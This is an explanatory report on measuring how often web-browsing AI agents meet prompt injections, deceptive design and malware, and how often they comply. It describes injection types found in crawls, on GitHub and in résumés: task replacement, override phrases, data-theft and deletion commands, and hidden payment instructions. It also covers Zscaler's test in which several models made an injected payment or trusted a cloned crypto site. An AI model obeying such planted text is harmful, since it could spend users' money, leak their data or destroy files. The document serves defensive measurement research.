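# How researchers measure AI web-browsing agents' exposure to malicious and manipulative web content

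## How a browsing agent meets harmful content, and what can be measured

A web-browsing agent is an AI system that opens web pages and clicks, types or downloads to carry out a task for its user. AI companies have recently released browsers with built-in agents, such as ChatGPT Atlas and Chrome with Gemini. In an example from the University of Washington, a user asks one of these agents to plan a holiday, and it opens tabs to research routes and restaurants, makes the reservations and adds them to a calendar. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "web agent" more broadly, to include chatbots that search the web and small custom programs that copy product data from shop listings.

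Browsing agents read pages written by strangers. Some pages contain text meant to take control of the agent, some use tricks that websites have long used to manipulate people, and some spread malicious software. Researchers measure how often agents encounter such content and what they do when they encounter it. These measurements require different methods, and the result of one is a poor predictor of the other.

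### One task, step by step

A browsing agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model cannot open a page by itself, so the software around it, called the harness, feeds it pages and turns its output into browser actions. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four steps, based on a survey of research papers and open-source projects.

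Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights in May, at under €120 a night and with free cancellation. The harness first interprets the goal by turning the request into a city, a pair of dates, a price ceiling and a cancellation condition. Some details remain unspecified, such as whether the agent may accept breakfast at extra cost.

The next step is perception, in which the harness loads a booking site and passes the page to the model in some form. The model then plans, which at this point may just mean choosing to sort the list by price. In the last step, acting, the harness finds the right control on the page and clicks it. The browser shows a new page and the cycle starts again from perception. A single booking can take many rounds, and each may bring in new text from strangers such as hotel owners, past guests and advertisers. Harmful content usually enters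 at perception, but it affects the user only if it also changes the plan and the action that follows.

A page representation is the form in which a page reaches the model. It may be HTML code, plain text, Markdown (text with light formatting marks), a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is the browser's structured list of a page's elements, made for screen readers. The representation partly determines what content the model can encounter. For example, a screenshot leaves out text that is in the HTML but never appears on screen. Words inside a picture may be lost when the harness extracts only text.

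Converting a page can remove or alter its harmful content, so two agents may behave differently because of the conversion rather than because one model is more careful, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseSafe++*, a large collection of test pages. Their own work gives some idea of the size of the problem. They wanted each piece of harmful text to appear in the HTML, the Markdown, the accessibility tree and the screenshot, and a clean copy of the page to look harmless in all four. When a page failed, they moved the text elsewhere on it and tried again, up to three attempts. Of 48,092 rewritten pages from real browsing, 33,561 passed.

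### Three kinds of harmful content

An injection, short for indirect prompt injection, is text or imagery on a page intended to make an AI system follow the page's author instead of its user. In the Lisbon example, a guest review might include a sentence asking AI assistants to describe the hotel as the best in the city. A human reader would find the sentence odd and ignore it.

Deceptive design, also known as a dark pattern, is an interface or message built to lead visitors into actions they don't want, without specifically addressing AI agents. For example, a booking form might have a pre-ticked box that adds a €9 breakfast. Scams work on the same principle with higher stakes, such as a copy of a hotel's website that takes deposits for rooms that do not exist.

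Malware is software that does things on a computer without the owner's consent. For example, a link labelled "city map" might download a program that changes the browser's home page. *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008), a Google study of malicious websites, distinguishes two ways malware arrives from the web. A site can trick visitors into downloading and running a program, or it can exploit a flaw in the browser so that the visit alone installs it (a drive-by download). An agent's model has to make a bad decision for the trick to work, but a drive-by download only requires it to open the page. Once the page has loaded, even a very cautious model offers little protection, and safety depends on the browser.

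These kinds overlap in practice. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people through false pretexts) more than blunt commands. Deception is still worth treating separately because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues, an agent that never obeyed an outside instruction could go wrong by acting on false data. For example, a hotel page that falsely advertises free cancellation contains no instruction, so even a perfect defence against injections would not block it.

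### Why a model can take page text for an instruction

Older software had a related problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers now prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, so the database treats the rest as data and never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains that this remedy doesn't work for language models because a model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Nothing in that process separates data from instructions, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is.

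Developers label each stretch of text with its source and train models to give a user's words more authority than a web page's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how well these labels work. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied the classifiers to conversations, they found that a text's style counted for more than its label. Text that sounded like a user's request registered as the user's even when it was labeled as outside material. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

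A more ordinary difficulty is that web pages also contain many legitimate instructions. An agent booking a room has to follow the line asking for an arrival date but ignore the out-of-place instruction in the guest review. A rule against following any instruction on a page would stop it from filling in a form.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first pictured a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a third party could attack a system without using it, by leaving text where the system would later read it. The researchers built mock applications on OpenAI's GPT-4, with prepared search results and emails, and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open. Text planted in a page changed the chatbot's behaviour. In one demonstration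 the chatbot tried to get the user's name, and in another it promoted a fake gift card. In most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. The paper showed that the attack was possible on a product in public use, but did not try to estimate how many such pages existed on the web.

### Exposure, susceptibility and harm

Exposure is how often the pages an agent reads contain harmful content. Susceptibility is how often the agent does what the content's author wants after reading that content. Researchers usually report susceptibility as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does so.

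Harm is distinct from both quantities and depends heavily on what the agent has permission to do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guideline, advises that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. One of its examples is a research assistant that browses freely in an isolated browser without the user's logins. Meta says an injection that reaches an agent without sensitive access has "no meaningful impact", but also that the rule does not protect against lesser outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

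AI browsers differ greatly in what they let their agents access. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* compares this access across seven of them. The same-origin policy is the long-standing rule that prevents one website from reading another's content in the same browser. In the least restrictive products, a malicious site whose prompt injection succeeds can use the agent to bypass that rule and steal content from other sites. University of Washington researchers found that four of the seven browsers allow this, and they carried out a working attack on one. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent able to do most of what a user can do in a browser could, after a successful attack, forward a sensitive email or send money.

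An invented example shows how much an attack success rate can differ from risk. Agent A summarises encyclopaedia and newspaper articles and has no logins. Agent B handles messages from strangers on a second-hand marketplace and can make payments. Each agent reads ten million pages a month across all its users.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read per month | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
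| Exposure (pages with an injection) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Injections met | 100 | 100,000 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 1% |
| Injections followed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Average loss each time | €1 | €200 |
| Total monthly loss | €50 | €200,000 |

In a laboratory test, A looks fifty times worse than B. In use, B follows twenty times as many injections and costs its users four thousand times as much. The calculation is a plain product:

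expected loss = pages read × exposure × susceptibility × average loss

It depends on the injections in the test resembling the ones the agent meets in use, and often they don't. Attackers can also choose their victims. If someone sends an injection straight to a seller's inbox, that seller's exposure is close to certain, however rare injections are on the web.

### What goes into an attack success rate

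The definition lets researchers choose which runs and actions to count, and these choices change the result. In another invented example, an agent does 200 test runs. In 80 of them it never opens the page with the injection. In the other 120 it reads the injection, starts the unwanted action 30 times and completes it 12 times. The attack success rate is 6% if the researcher divides completed actions by all runs, 10% if they divide them by only the runs in which the agent read the injection, and 25% if they use those same runs but count every action the agent started. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell how it was calculated.

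The 18 unfinished attempts are also hard to interpret, because the agent may have decided against the action or may have been unable to find the button. Wu and colleagues warn that counting every failed attack as a successful defence makes less capable agents look secure.

One safeguard is to define a successful attack before the test begins. In their agent tests, Chen and colleagues write down the attacker's goal for each case, run the agent in a closed environment with invented files and messages, and have a program check the agent's answer, the state of the environment or both against that goal. Other experiments measure something narrower. Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise web pages that contained injections, which shows whether a model complies with the injected text but not whether a complete agent, with a browser and permissions, would go on to do damage.

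### Counting harmful pages

Studies of exposure have a different weakness, because they need a detector to pick harmful pages out of a very large number. Detectors make mistakes, including false positives, which are harmless pages flagged as harmful. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases typical of injections and found 31,206 matches, of which they confirmed 15,387 after checking. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about injections.

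AI models used as detectors also flag harmless pages. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models but flagged 14 to 15% of harmless pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5% but missed more injections. The harmless pages were copies of the attacked pages without the injection, so the rates on ordinary pages may differ. If 100 pages in 100,000 carry an injection and the detector flags 14% of the rest, it will return about 14,000 harmless pages and at most 100 real cases. A raw count of flagged pages would then consist almost entirely of false positives.

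Provos and colleagues faced the same problem in 2007, when they measured drive-by downloads for Google, and they handled it in two stages. The first was a fast filter that processed roughly a billion pages a day. They set it to flag about one harmless page in a thousand, and at that setting it caught around 60% of the malicious ones. About a million addresses a day therefore went on to the second stage. A virtual machine with an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer opened each address and ran for about two minutes while the system watched for new processes and for changes to files and settings. An address counted as malicious only if these changes passed a threshold and at least one antivirus scanner also raised an alarm. About 25,000 new addresses a day met both conditions.

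Between January and October 2007, the second stage examined 66,534,330 addresses and found 3,417,590 malicious ones (5.1%) on 181,699 sites. This percentage does not estimate how much of the web was malicious, because the filter had already flagged most of the addresses as suspicious. Provos and colleagues also cautioned that such totals do not necessarily reflect what users encounter.

They therefore also looked at searches. On average, about 1.3% of Google queries returned at least one address that the system had labelled malicious. Of the million addresses that appeared most often in results, about 6,000 (0.6%) belonged to sites that had been malicious at some point in the ten months. These figures are closer to a measure of exposure, though a link can appear in results without being visited. The effect of the unit of counting is clearest in their advertising figures. Only about 2% of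 the malicious sites delivered their malware through adverts, but the share was 12% when sites were weighted by how often they appeared in search results, because adverts tend to run on popular sites.

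## Crawls that search the public web for injections

Khodayari and colleagues have made the most detailed count so far of injections on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion URLs from a single month and checked the matches by hand. Their data imply that about 8 in every million pages contain an injection. That figure is based on only part of their collection, and it applies to a page picked at random, whereas agents visit pages relevant to their users' tasks.

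### How the search worked

Most of the material came from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of the web roughly every month. The researchers divided the files of the October 2025 snapshot among 50 parallel programs, each of which stopped after 25 million URLs. Together, the programs covered about half of the snapshot, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24,834,442 hosts (a host is the server name in a web address and usually corresponds to one website). The collection took about four weeks and produced roughly 200 terabytes of data.

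Common Crawl can miss servers that no other site links to. To find some of these, the researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet by IP address and record what each machine sends back.

The researchers searched for fixed phrases because machine-learning detectors would have cost too much at this scale. They gathered examples from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, and picked out recurring patterns, such as telling a model to drop its earlier instructions or giving it a new role. They then swapped in other verbs and nouns to catch variations in wording, which produced 3,963 phrases. The Aho–Corasick algorithm looks for all of them in a single pass through a page, so adding phrases hardly slows the search.

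| Source | Matches | Confirmed injections | Pages with an injection | Hosts with an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

Some hosts turned up in more than one source, so the last column adds up to more than its total.

### Why about half the matches were false

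A phrase search matches quoted instructions as well as real ones, so it also picks up tutorials and news articles about injections. Of the 999 Common Crawl hosts with a match, 714 had no real injection.

A program saved the 1,000 characters around each match, noted which part of the page it was in, and grouped matches that shared these features so that a reviewer could judge each group together. Four reviewers first labeled a random sample of 1,000 grouped matches to learn the common harmless types. They extended those labels to similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser, and read the remaining unresolved matches individually. They accepted a match if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, and rejected it if the text only described or quoted one. They also cross-checked 200 entries from each reviewer for consistency.

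As an exception, the reviewers accepted every match in an HTTP header, the block of technical information that a server sends before the page. They reasoned that such phrases serve no purpose in standard headers, so anyone who put one there meant it for a machine. This rule accounts for 7,887 of the 15,387 confirmed injections. It probably also explains why nearly all the Censys and Shodan matches passed, because most of the hosts with header injections must have come from those two services. Of the 23,319 matches in the pages themselves, only 7,500 (32%) were confirmed as injections.

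Phrase matching can do much worse on a site where people discuss security. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, built a similar list of 3,721 phrases and tried it on a month of posts from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. After they removed the output of automated review tools and text by the projects' owners, 116 of the remaining 123 matches were false. Fifty-three were ordinary English that happened to fit a phrase, and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack.

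Checking by hand removes false matches but cannot recover injections that the search phrases missed, so Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, especially for disguised text and languages other than English. Many of the phrases were variations on commands to replace the model's current task, and a page that steered an agent with a plausible false statement would not have matched. Their finding that 99% of the injections try to replace the task outright, with little use of subtle persuasion, therefore describes only the injections that this method can find.

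### Rates from Common Crawl alone

The Censys and Shodan finds cannot count towards prevalence. The researchers asked both services for machines whose responses contained one of the phrases, and received only those. They have no matching count of machines without the phrases, so there is nothing to divide by. Common Crawl does supply a total, because the researchers went through every URL in their half of the snapshot whether or not it contained anything suspicious:

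9,676 pages ÷ 1.2 billion URLs ≈ 8 per million

285 hosts ÷ 24.8 million hosts ≈ 11 per million

Dividing all 2,042 hosts by the 24.8 million in Common Crawl would mix the sources and give 82 per million, seven times too high. Nakibly and Babo divide all 15,300 injections by 1.2 billion pages to get a rate of roughly 13 per million pages for the open web. Their injection count includes the Censys and Shodan finds, and a page with three injections adds three to it.

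At 8 per million, an agent that read pages at random would encounter an injection about once every 124,000 pages. An agent reading 100 pages a day would take more than three years to read that many. If a company's agents read ten million random pages a month, they would encounter about 80 injections in that time.

The page rate is the chance that a randomly chosen page has an injection, so a few large sites can dominate it. In Common Crawl, the average affected host had 34 affected pages and 42 injections. The host with the most injections in the whole collection had 2,180, about one in seven of the total. If its owner changed one page template, the page rate could drop noticeably while the host rate barely changed.

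The host rate better reflects how many site owners are involved, because it counts a site with one affected page the same as a site with a thousand. Two common injections appear on similar numbers of pages but very different numbers of hosts. One, a request for a story on a given subject, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The other, an instruction to the model to repeat a fixed piece of text without end, appears on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts.

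The host rate also depends on how much of each site the crawler covered. A host counts as affected if any of its crawled pages has an injection, so processing the other half of the snapshot would probably have found injections on hosts that had none in the first half. The page rate doesn't tend to rise as more pages are processed.

### Much of the text never reaches the screen

Neither rate measures whether an agent's model would receive the injected text. Browsers do not display HTTP headers, so an agent that works from screenshots or the accessibility tree would normally never encounter the 7,887 injections in them. A simpler agent that downloads the raw response might pass them straight to its model. Many other injections are in parts of the page that browsers also do not display, such as programmers' comments and the structured data that sites provide for search engines. Together, the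 injections in headers and in these parts of the page make up about 70% of the collection.

That leaves 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements. In January 2026 the researchers loaded the pages in an automated browser, waited 30 seconds for each to finish rendering, and checked whether a person could see the text. Only 236 of the injections were visible. Another 2,703 were in the page but hidden, most often by giving the text nearly the same colour as its background or by covering it with something else. The rest were gone or were on pages that would not load.

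An agent that works only from screenshots would therefore encounter far fewer than 8 injections per million pages. An agent that converts pages to plain text could read the hidden ones, because the conversion removes the styling that hid them. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 tests of how models respond to these injections in different page formats, but the counts above cover only what is on the page.

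### Who wrote the injections, and why

In the attack that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, an outsider leaves text where someone else's AI system will read it. On the public web, site operators usually write the injections themselves. Khodayari and colleagues attribute 79.9% of the injections to site operators and 20.1% to third parties whose material a platform publishes, such as employers on a job board. Comments and other user posts account for 1.4%. The categories overlap slightly. Common Crawl contains little social media, which may partly explain why the share from user posts is so low.

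The researchers grouped the injections by meaning, and two of the researchers then assigned purposes to each group. An injection could have several purposes, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387. The figures cover all three sources.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
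| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting something or managing a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive injections are instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers or one word repeated millions of times. Only 157 contain commands that would delete files or databases if an AI system carried them out. In many of the protective injections, site owners object to AI companies training models on their content. The protective and disruptive groups overlap because some site owners state a copyright claim and then tell the model to produce nonsense.

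Injections meant to detect bots are often hidden in job advert or sign-up form text. They ask any AI system to include a particular phrase in its reply, which shows that a bot wrote it. A smaller number ask the agent to contact a web address that exists only to record such visits.

The promotional injections are the closest to ordinary commercial manipulation. They are instructions for models to recommend a product, write only positive reviews or treat one page as the authority on its subject. They are likely to matter more than the pranks to someone using an agent to choose a hotel, because a slanted answer would look normal.

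Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft target a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the other four target secrets such as access keys. The 13 attempts appear on ten pages. Even if all ten came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million.

Most of these texts seem to be aimed at programs that collect pages in bulk, but browsing assistants read the same pages. Text meant to spoil an AI company's training data could therefore affect an assistant, even if the site owner did not intend to target assistants or their users. For example, the assistant could return random numbers to a user who asked for a price comparison.

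### Fifty-four templates

The injections are also highly repetitive. The researchers replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders and then grouped texts that shared most of their words. This reduced 15,387 injections to 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, a request for random numbers, occurs 3,504 times on 373 hosts, while 144 templates occur only once.

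Khodayari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that injection is becoming a routine practice, but note that their data do not show coordination. Their interpretation may overstate how many people independently decided to add injections. The request for endless repetition appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the affected hosts in the collection, and almost always exactly once per host. Nearly the same number of hosts, 1,017, use an unusual header, X-LLM. The simplest explanation is a single operator, or server software with that header built in, but the published counts are not enough to confirm this.

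Because of this repetition, a filter for a few dozen templates would catch most of the injections the study found. The filter would protect less well against someone who writes new text for a particular target, which the study's search phrases would also be less likely to match.

### How long injections stay online

To see how old the injections were, the researchers looked up earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already had an injection three months before October 2025. The share was 77.3% six months before and 65.8% twelve months before.

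These figures show that most of the injections were not new, but they do not give the probability that an injection will last a year. The researchers started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so one added in late 2024 and removed the following summer would not be in the sample. The sample therefore favours long-lived injections and would overstate how long injections usually last.

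By the visibility check in January 2026, about three months after the October crawl, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements (34%) had disappeared. Some had been in job adverts that had since closed or in forms that had changed. The check left out headers, comments and structured data, which site owners may rarely revise, so it covers a different group of injections from the twelve-month figure. Still, text in the main body of a page seems to come and go faster than that figure suggests.

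The look-back also provides little evidence about growth. Two thirds of the pages had an injection a year earlier, but nobody knows how many other pages had one then that was later removed. Measuring a trend would require repeating the full search on several snapshots.

### Popular sites and where agents go

Khodayari and colleagues compared the affected sites with Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. Injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000, with injections concentrated between ranks 100,000 and one million.

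This makes 8 per million a doubtful estimate of what agents encounter. Common Crawl gives a page on an obscure blog the same weight as a page that millions of people open each day. If agents spend most of their time on well-known shops, news sites and booking services, they will meet fewer injections per page than the average suggests. The relevant figure is a weighted one:

exposure = the sum, over all groups of sites, of (share of the agent's visits × injection rate in that group)

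Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 95% of its visits to well-known sites, where one page in a million has an injection, and 5% to obscure sites, where 40 in a million do. It would encounter about 3 pages with injections per million visits, two thirds of them on obscure sites. An agent that follows search results to obscure sites could therefore encounter several times as many injections as one that stays on a few large sites, even if both open the same number of pages.

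Injection rates also varied by type of site. Job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services had raised rates even in some of the more popular ranges, while banking and air travel had comparatively low ones. Shopping and job hunting are obvious tasks to give an agent, so the tasks people choose could push exposure back up. Measuring the net effect would require records of the pages agents open, which a crawl does not contain. The Google malware study of 2007 handled a similar problem by weighting malicious sites by how often they appeared in search results. Khodayari and colleagues give rates by rank and topic but no equivalent weighting for agents.

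### Google's scan

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a report on its search of Common Crawl for injections. Google first filtered the pages for well-known injection phrases. Its Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by intent and by whether it fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the remaining cases.

The second stage addresses the problem that took up so much of the other team's time, which was separating real injections from quoted ones. An injection quoted in an article about injections fits its surroundings, and a language model can detect this without a hand-written rule. But Google, like the other team, began with a list of phrases, so Gemini never assessed pages whose injections used unusual wording.

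Google sorted most of the injections it found into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and two malicious types, data theft and destruction. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources. One promotional text looked as though a commercial marketing tool had generated it. The malicious injections were crude. Google found a few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The destructive injections tried to delete the files on a user's computer, and Google thought they were unlikely to succeed.

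Both studies found that serious attacks on the open web are rare and that the motives are mixed, but they classify injections differently. Khodayari and colleagues class demands for nonsense output as offensive, which makes more than half of their collection offensive. Google would probably call many of the same texts harmless pranks. Differences between the two reports in the share of "attacks" would therefore mostly reflect their definitions.

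Starting from known phrases also weakens Google's finding that the injections were unsophisticated. A skilled attacker has good reason to avoid wording that every filter looks for, and the first stage would miss pages without that wording. Google acknowledges that its approach might miss uncommon wording and that the limited sophistication it saw may not reflect the full range of injections. The result is good evidence that crude injections are common among those that use familiar phrases, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

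Google also repeated the scan on several snapshots and reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of cases at either date. Random variation could easily produce a rise from 25 to 33 cases, but would be unlikely to explain a rise from 2,500 to 3,300, though both are 32%. Even the larger rise could come from one large website adding the same text to 800 pages. Google does not state whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which it says range from two to three billion pages.

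The other collection roughly indicates the likely scale. Its nearest equivalents to Google's malicious category are 157 destructive commands and 13 attempts at data theft, on at most 34 hosts in total. If Google's baseline was near that size, two or three websites could have produced the whole increase. The increase is a reason to repeat the measurement but is too little evidence for a forecast, though Google does expect attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

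Google left social media out of the April report and announced a separate study of it. That study does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

### Later scans

Other researchers have since looked at narrower parts of the web. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Andrews works for Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for AI agents. The scan found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, but on 7,271 of them the header pointed to another resource, such as a file describing the site for language models. Only 30 sites sent an injection, and on 22 of them it was a prank. The few injections meant to trigger real actions could work only on an agent with the necessary capabilities, such as database access.

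Khodayari and colleagues found header injections on about 1,640 hosts, most of them from outside Common Crawl. Andrews found very few on the sites that Common Crawl visits, so headers appear to be a less widespread channel there than the host count suggests. This difference supports keeping the Censys and Shodan finds separate. In a follow-up scan a week later, Signals Corps read the llms.txt files that 113,457 sites publish for language models and found two injection attempts.

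After their trial with phrases failed, Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub posts (bug reports, proposed code changes and comments) for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to AI agents. About 4.9 million posts contained such text. Two language models, used one after the other, narrowed these to 13,141 suspicious cases. After removing text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own templates, the researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 cases by hand and found 2,281 with hidden text addressed to an AI system, or 16 per million posts searched.

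This is twice the rate for web pages, but two thirds of the cases were projects passing messages to their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million posts. The second language model had labelled 1,019 of the hand-reviewed posts as attacks, but the reviewers upheld only 32. They found the other 11 among posts the model had put in a milder category. Google's scan also relied on a language model before its human review, and without that review its malicious category might have been badly inflated.

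The GitHub data also show why growth rates should be reported with the underlying counts. Nakibly and Babo had every new public bug report and proposed change from June to September 2026, so they could calculate exact monthly rates. Hidden text for AI systems rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million, but almost all the steady growth came from projects coordinating their own agents. The monthly number of attacks was 15, 5, 8 and 4, with no clear trend, and 11 of the 15 in June were copies of one text that a single account posted on one day.

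The targets also differed from those on the open web. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were aimed at projects run by six large technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project used, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's configuration. On the open web, where site operators write most of the injections themselves, popular sites have lower injection rates. On GitHub, anyone with an account can post to a famous project, and the project's agent will probably read it. Popular sites that let strangers post may therefore be prime targets, even if those whose owners control the text are safe for agents.

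Injections can be much more common where people have a strong motive to use them. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated detector flagged hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, about 1%. In validation tests, about 86% of the flagged résumés were real cases, but the detector also missed some, and the researchers consider 1% a conservative estimate. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections promoting a job candidate in their entire collection. Job applicants have good reason to think that an AI system will read their résumé, and they stand to gain if it ranks them higher. A crawl of the public web would therefore greatly underestimate how often an agent that screens applications encounters hidden injections.

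## Harmful pages recorded by security products and by a deployed AI browser

A crawler selects its own pages and usually retrieves only what a site shows to an anonymous visitor. Telemetry, the records that a deployed product sends back to its maker, comes from pages that a customer's browser, firewall or agent opened during real use. It therefore reflects where people and agents go, which the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues could not. It can also cover emails, shared documents and pages behind a login, and it includes the date of each encounter.

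Telemetry has its own selection problems. One company's customers are not a cross-section of web users. A product usually keeps a page only if its detector found something suspicious, so outsiders have no record of the harmless pages and cannot work out the rate of harmful ones. Other researchers also cannot repeat a study of private customer records, as they can with a search of Common Crawl, which they can download.

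### Palo Alto Networks' cases

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a report in March 2026 on injections found in its telemetry. It describes twelve cases. Four are meant to make an agent pay for a subscription, make a donation, buy running shoes, or transfer $5,000 to a stranger's account. Two contain commands to destroy data. Of the other six, one promotes an imitation betting site, one requests confidential company information, one praises a job applicant, one demands favourable reviews of a spa, and two are meant to fill the model's answer with nonsense.

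These twelve cases are illustrations, not a representative sample. Palo Alto Networks rates eight of them as high or critical in severity. Across the telemetry, the most common intent was irrelevant output (28.6%), which the company rates as low in severity, followed by data destruction (14.2%).

Palo Alto Networks says it bases severity ratings on what the text asks for because it has little visibility into which techniques succeed. A hidden sentence telling an AI system to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if the agent reading it has no access to a database.

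The 14.2% is also far above the figure from Khodayari and colleagues' crawl, where destructive commands make up about 1% of the collection. The difference may be real, because security products concentrate on malicious sites. But Palo Alto Networks does not publish the total behind its percentages or state whether they are shares of pages, sites or detections. If they are shares of detections, a single page that many customers opened could account for much of the 14.2%.

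Palo Alto Networks attributes 85.2% of the injections to social engineering, but it uses the label so broadly that the figure does little to support OpenAI's view that real attacks increasingly rely on false pretexts. All twelve cases carry the label, including a page that simply tells the model to repeat one word millions of times. Khodayari and colleagues would class most such texts as blunt attempts to replace the task.

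Palo Alto Networks devotes the most space to a thirteenth page, which it first reported in December 2025. The page sells "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and contains 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Palo Alto Networks believes this was the first reported real injection of its kind, and its heading calls the case a bypass. However, the company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker. The page is good evidence that a scammer tried the technique. The injection targeted ad checkers rather than browsing agents, although an agent shopping for glasses could still fall for the fake discount.

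### Forcepoint and Zscaler

Forcepoint, another security company, published a list of ten sites in April 2026 in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Sewani describes the source as telemetry, but the method resembles a crawl, because Forcepoint's researchers searched publicly accessible sites for four phrases typical of injections. Sewani acknowledges that security articles contain the same phrases, as the crawl's reviewers also found, and gives no rate.

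One of the ten sites has the $5,000 payment instruction that Palo Alto Networks also found there. Others have instructions to provide an access key, make a donation or delete what appears to be a backup folder. Several look more like jokes or self-promotion. One has an instruction to write a poem about corn instead of an answer, and another has instructions to credit the site's author and scatter the word "cows" through the summary. Sewani classes the corn poem as a denial-of-service attack, so the list of categories alone gives a more alarming picture than the pages do.

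Sewani also argues that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compared the list with Google's scan from the same week, reports that neither team had evidence of a sophisticated or coordinated campaign. Site owners who copied a well-known joke from one another would also produce similar wording. Sewani presents each of the ten cases as a sequence that ends in a real action by an agent, but does not identify any agent that took one.

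Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two campaigns and reports a test of whether they work. One campaign used a fake documentation site for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. Hidden text told the agent it could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The site's owner had filled the page with search terms to raise its search ranking, so an agent could reach it during an ordinary coding task. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories that linked to similar sites, including the running-shoe page from Palo Alto Networks' list.

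The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested. The site also showed its payment page to human developers. These payments are therefore not evidence that an agent ever paid.

To see whether an agent would make the payment, Zscaler built one with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. Four models made the payment: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models.

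The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to treat the copy as the official site. No model accepted the copy when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web pages but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent had only the copy. Zscaler adds these together as two failures in 26, although each setup produced only one. The results come from a test environment and give a yes or no for each model rather than a success rate over repeated runs, though Zscaler calls them "measurable real-world impact".

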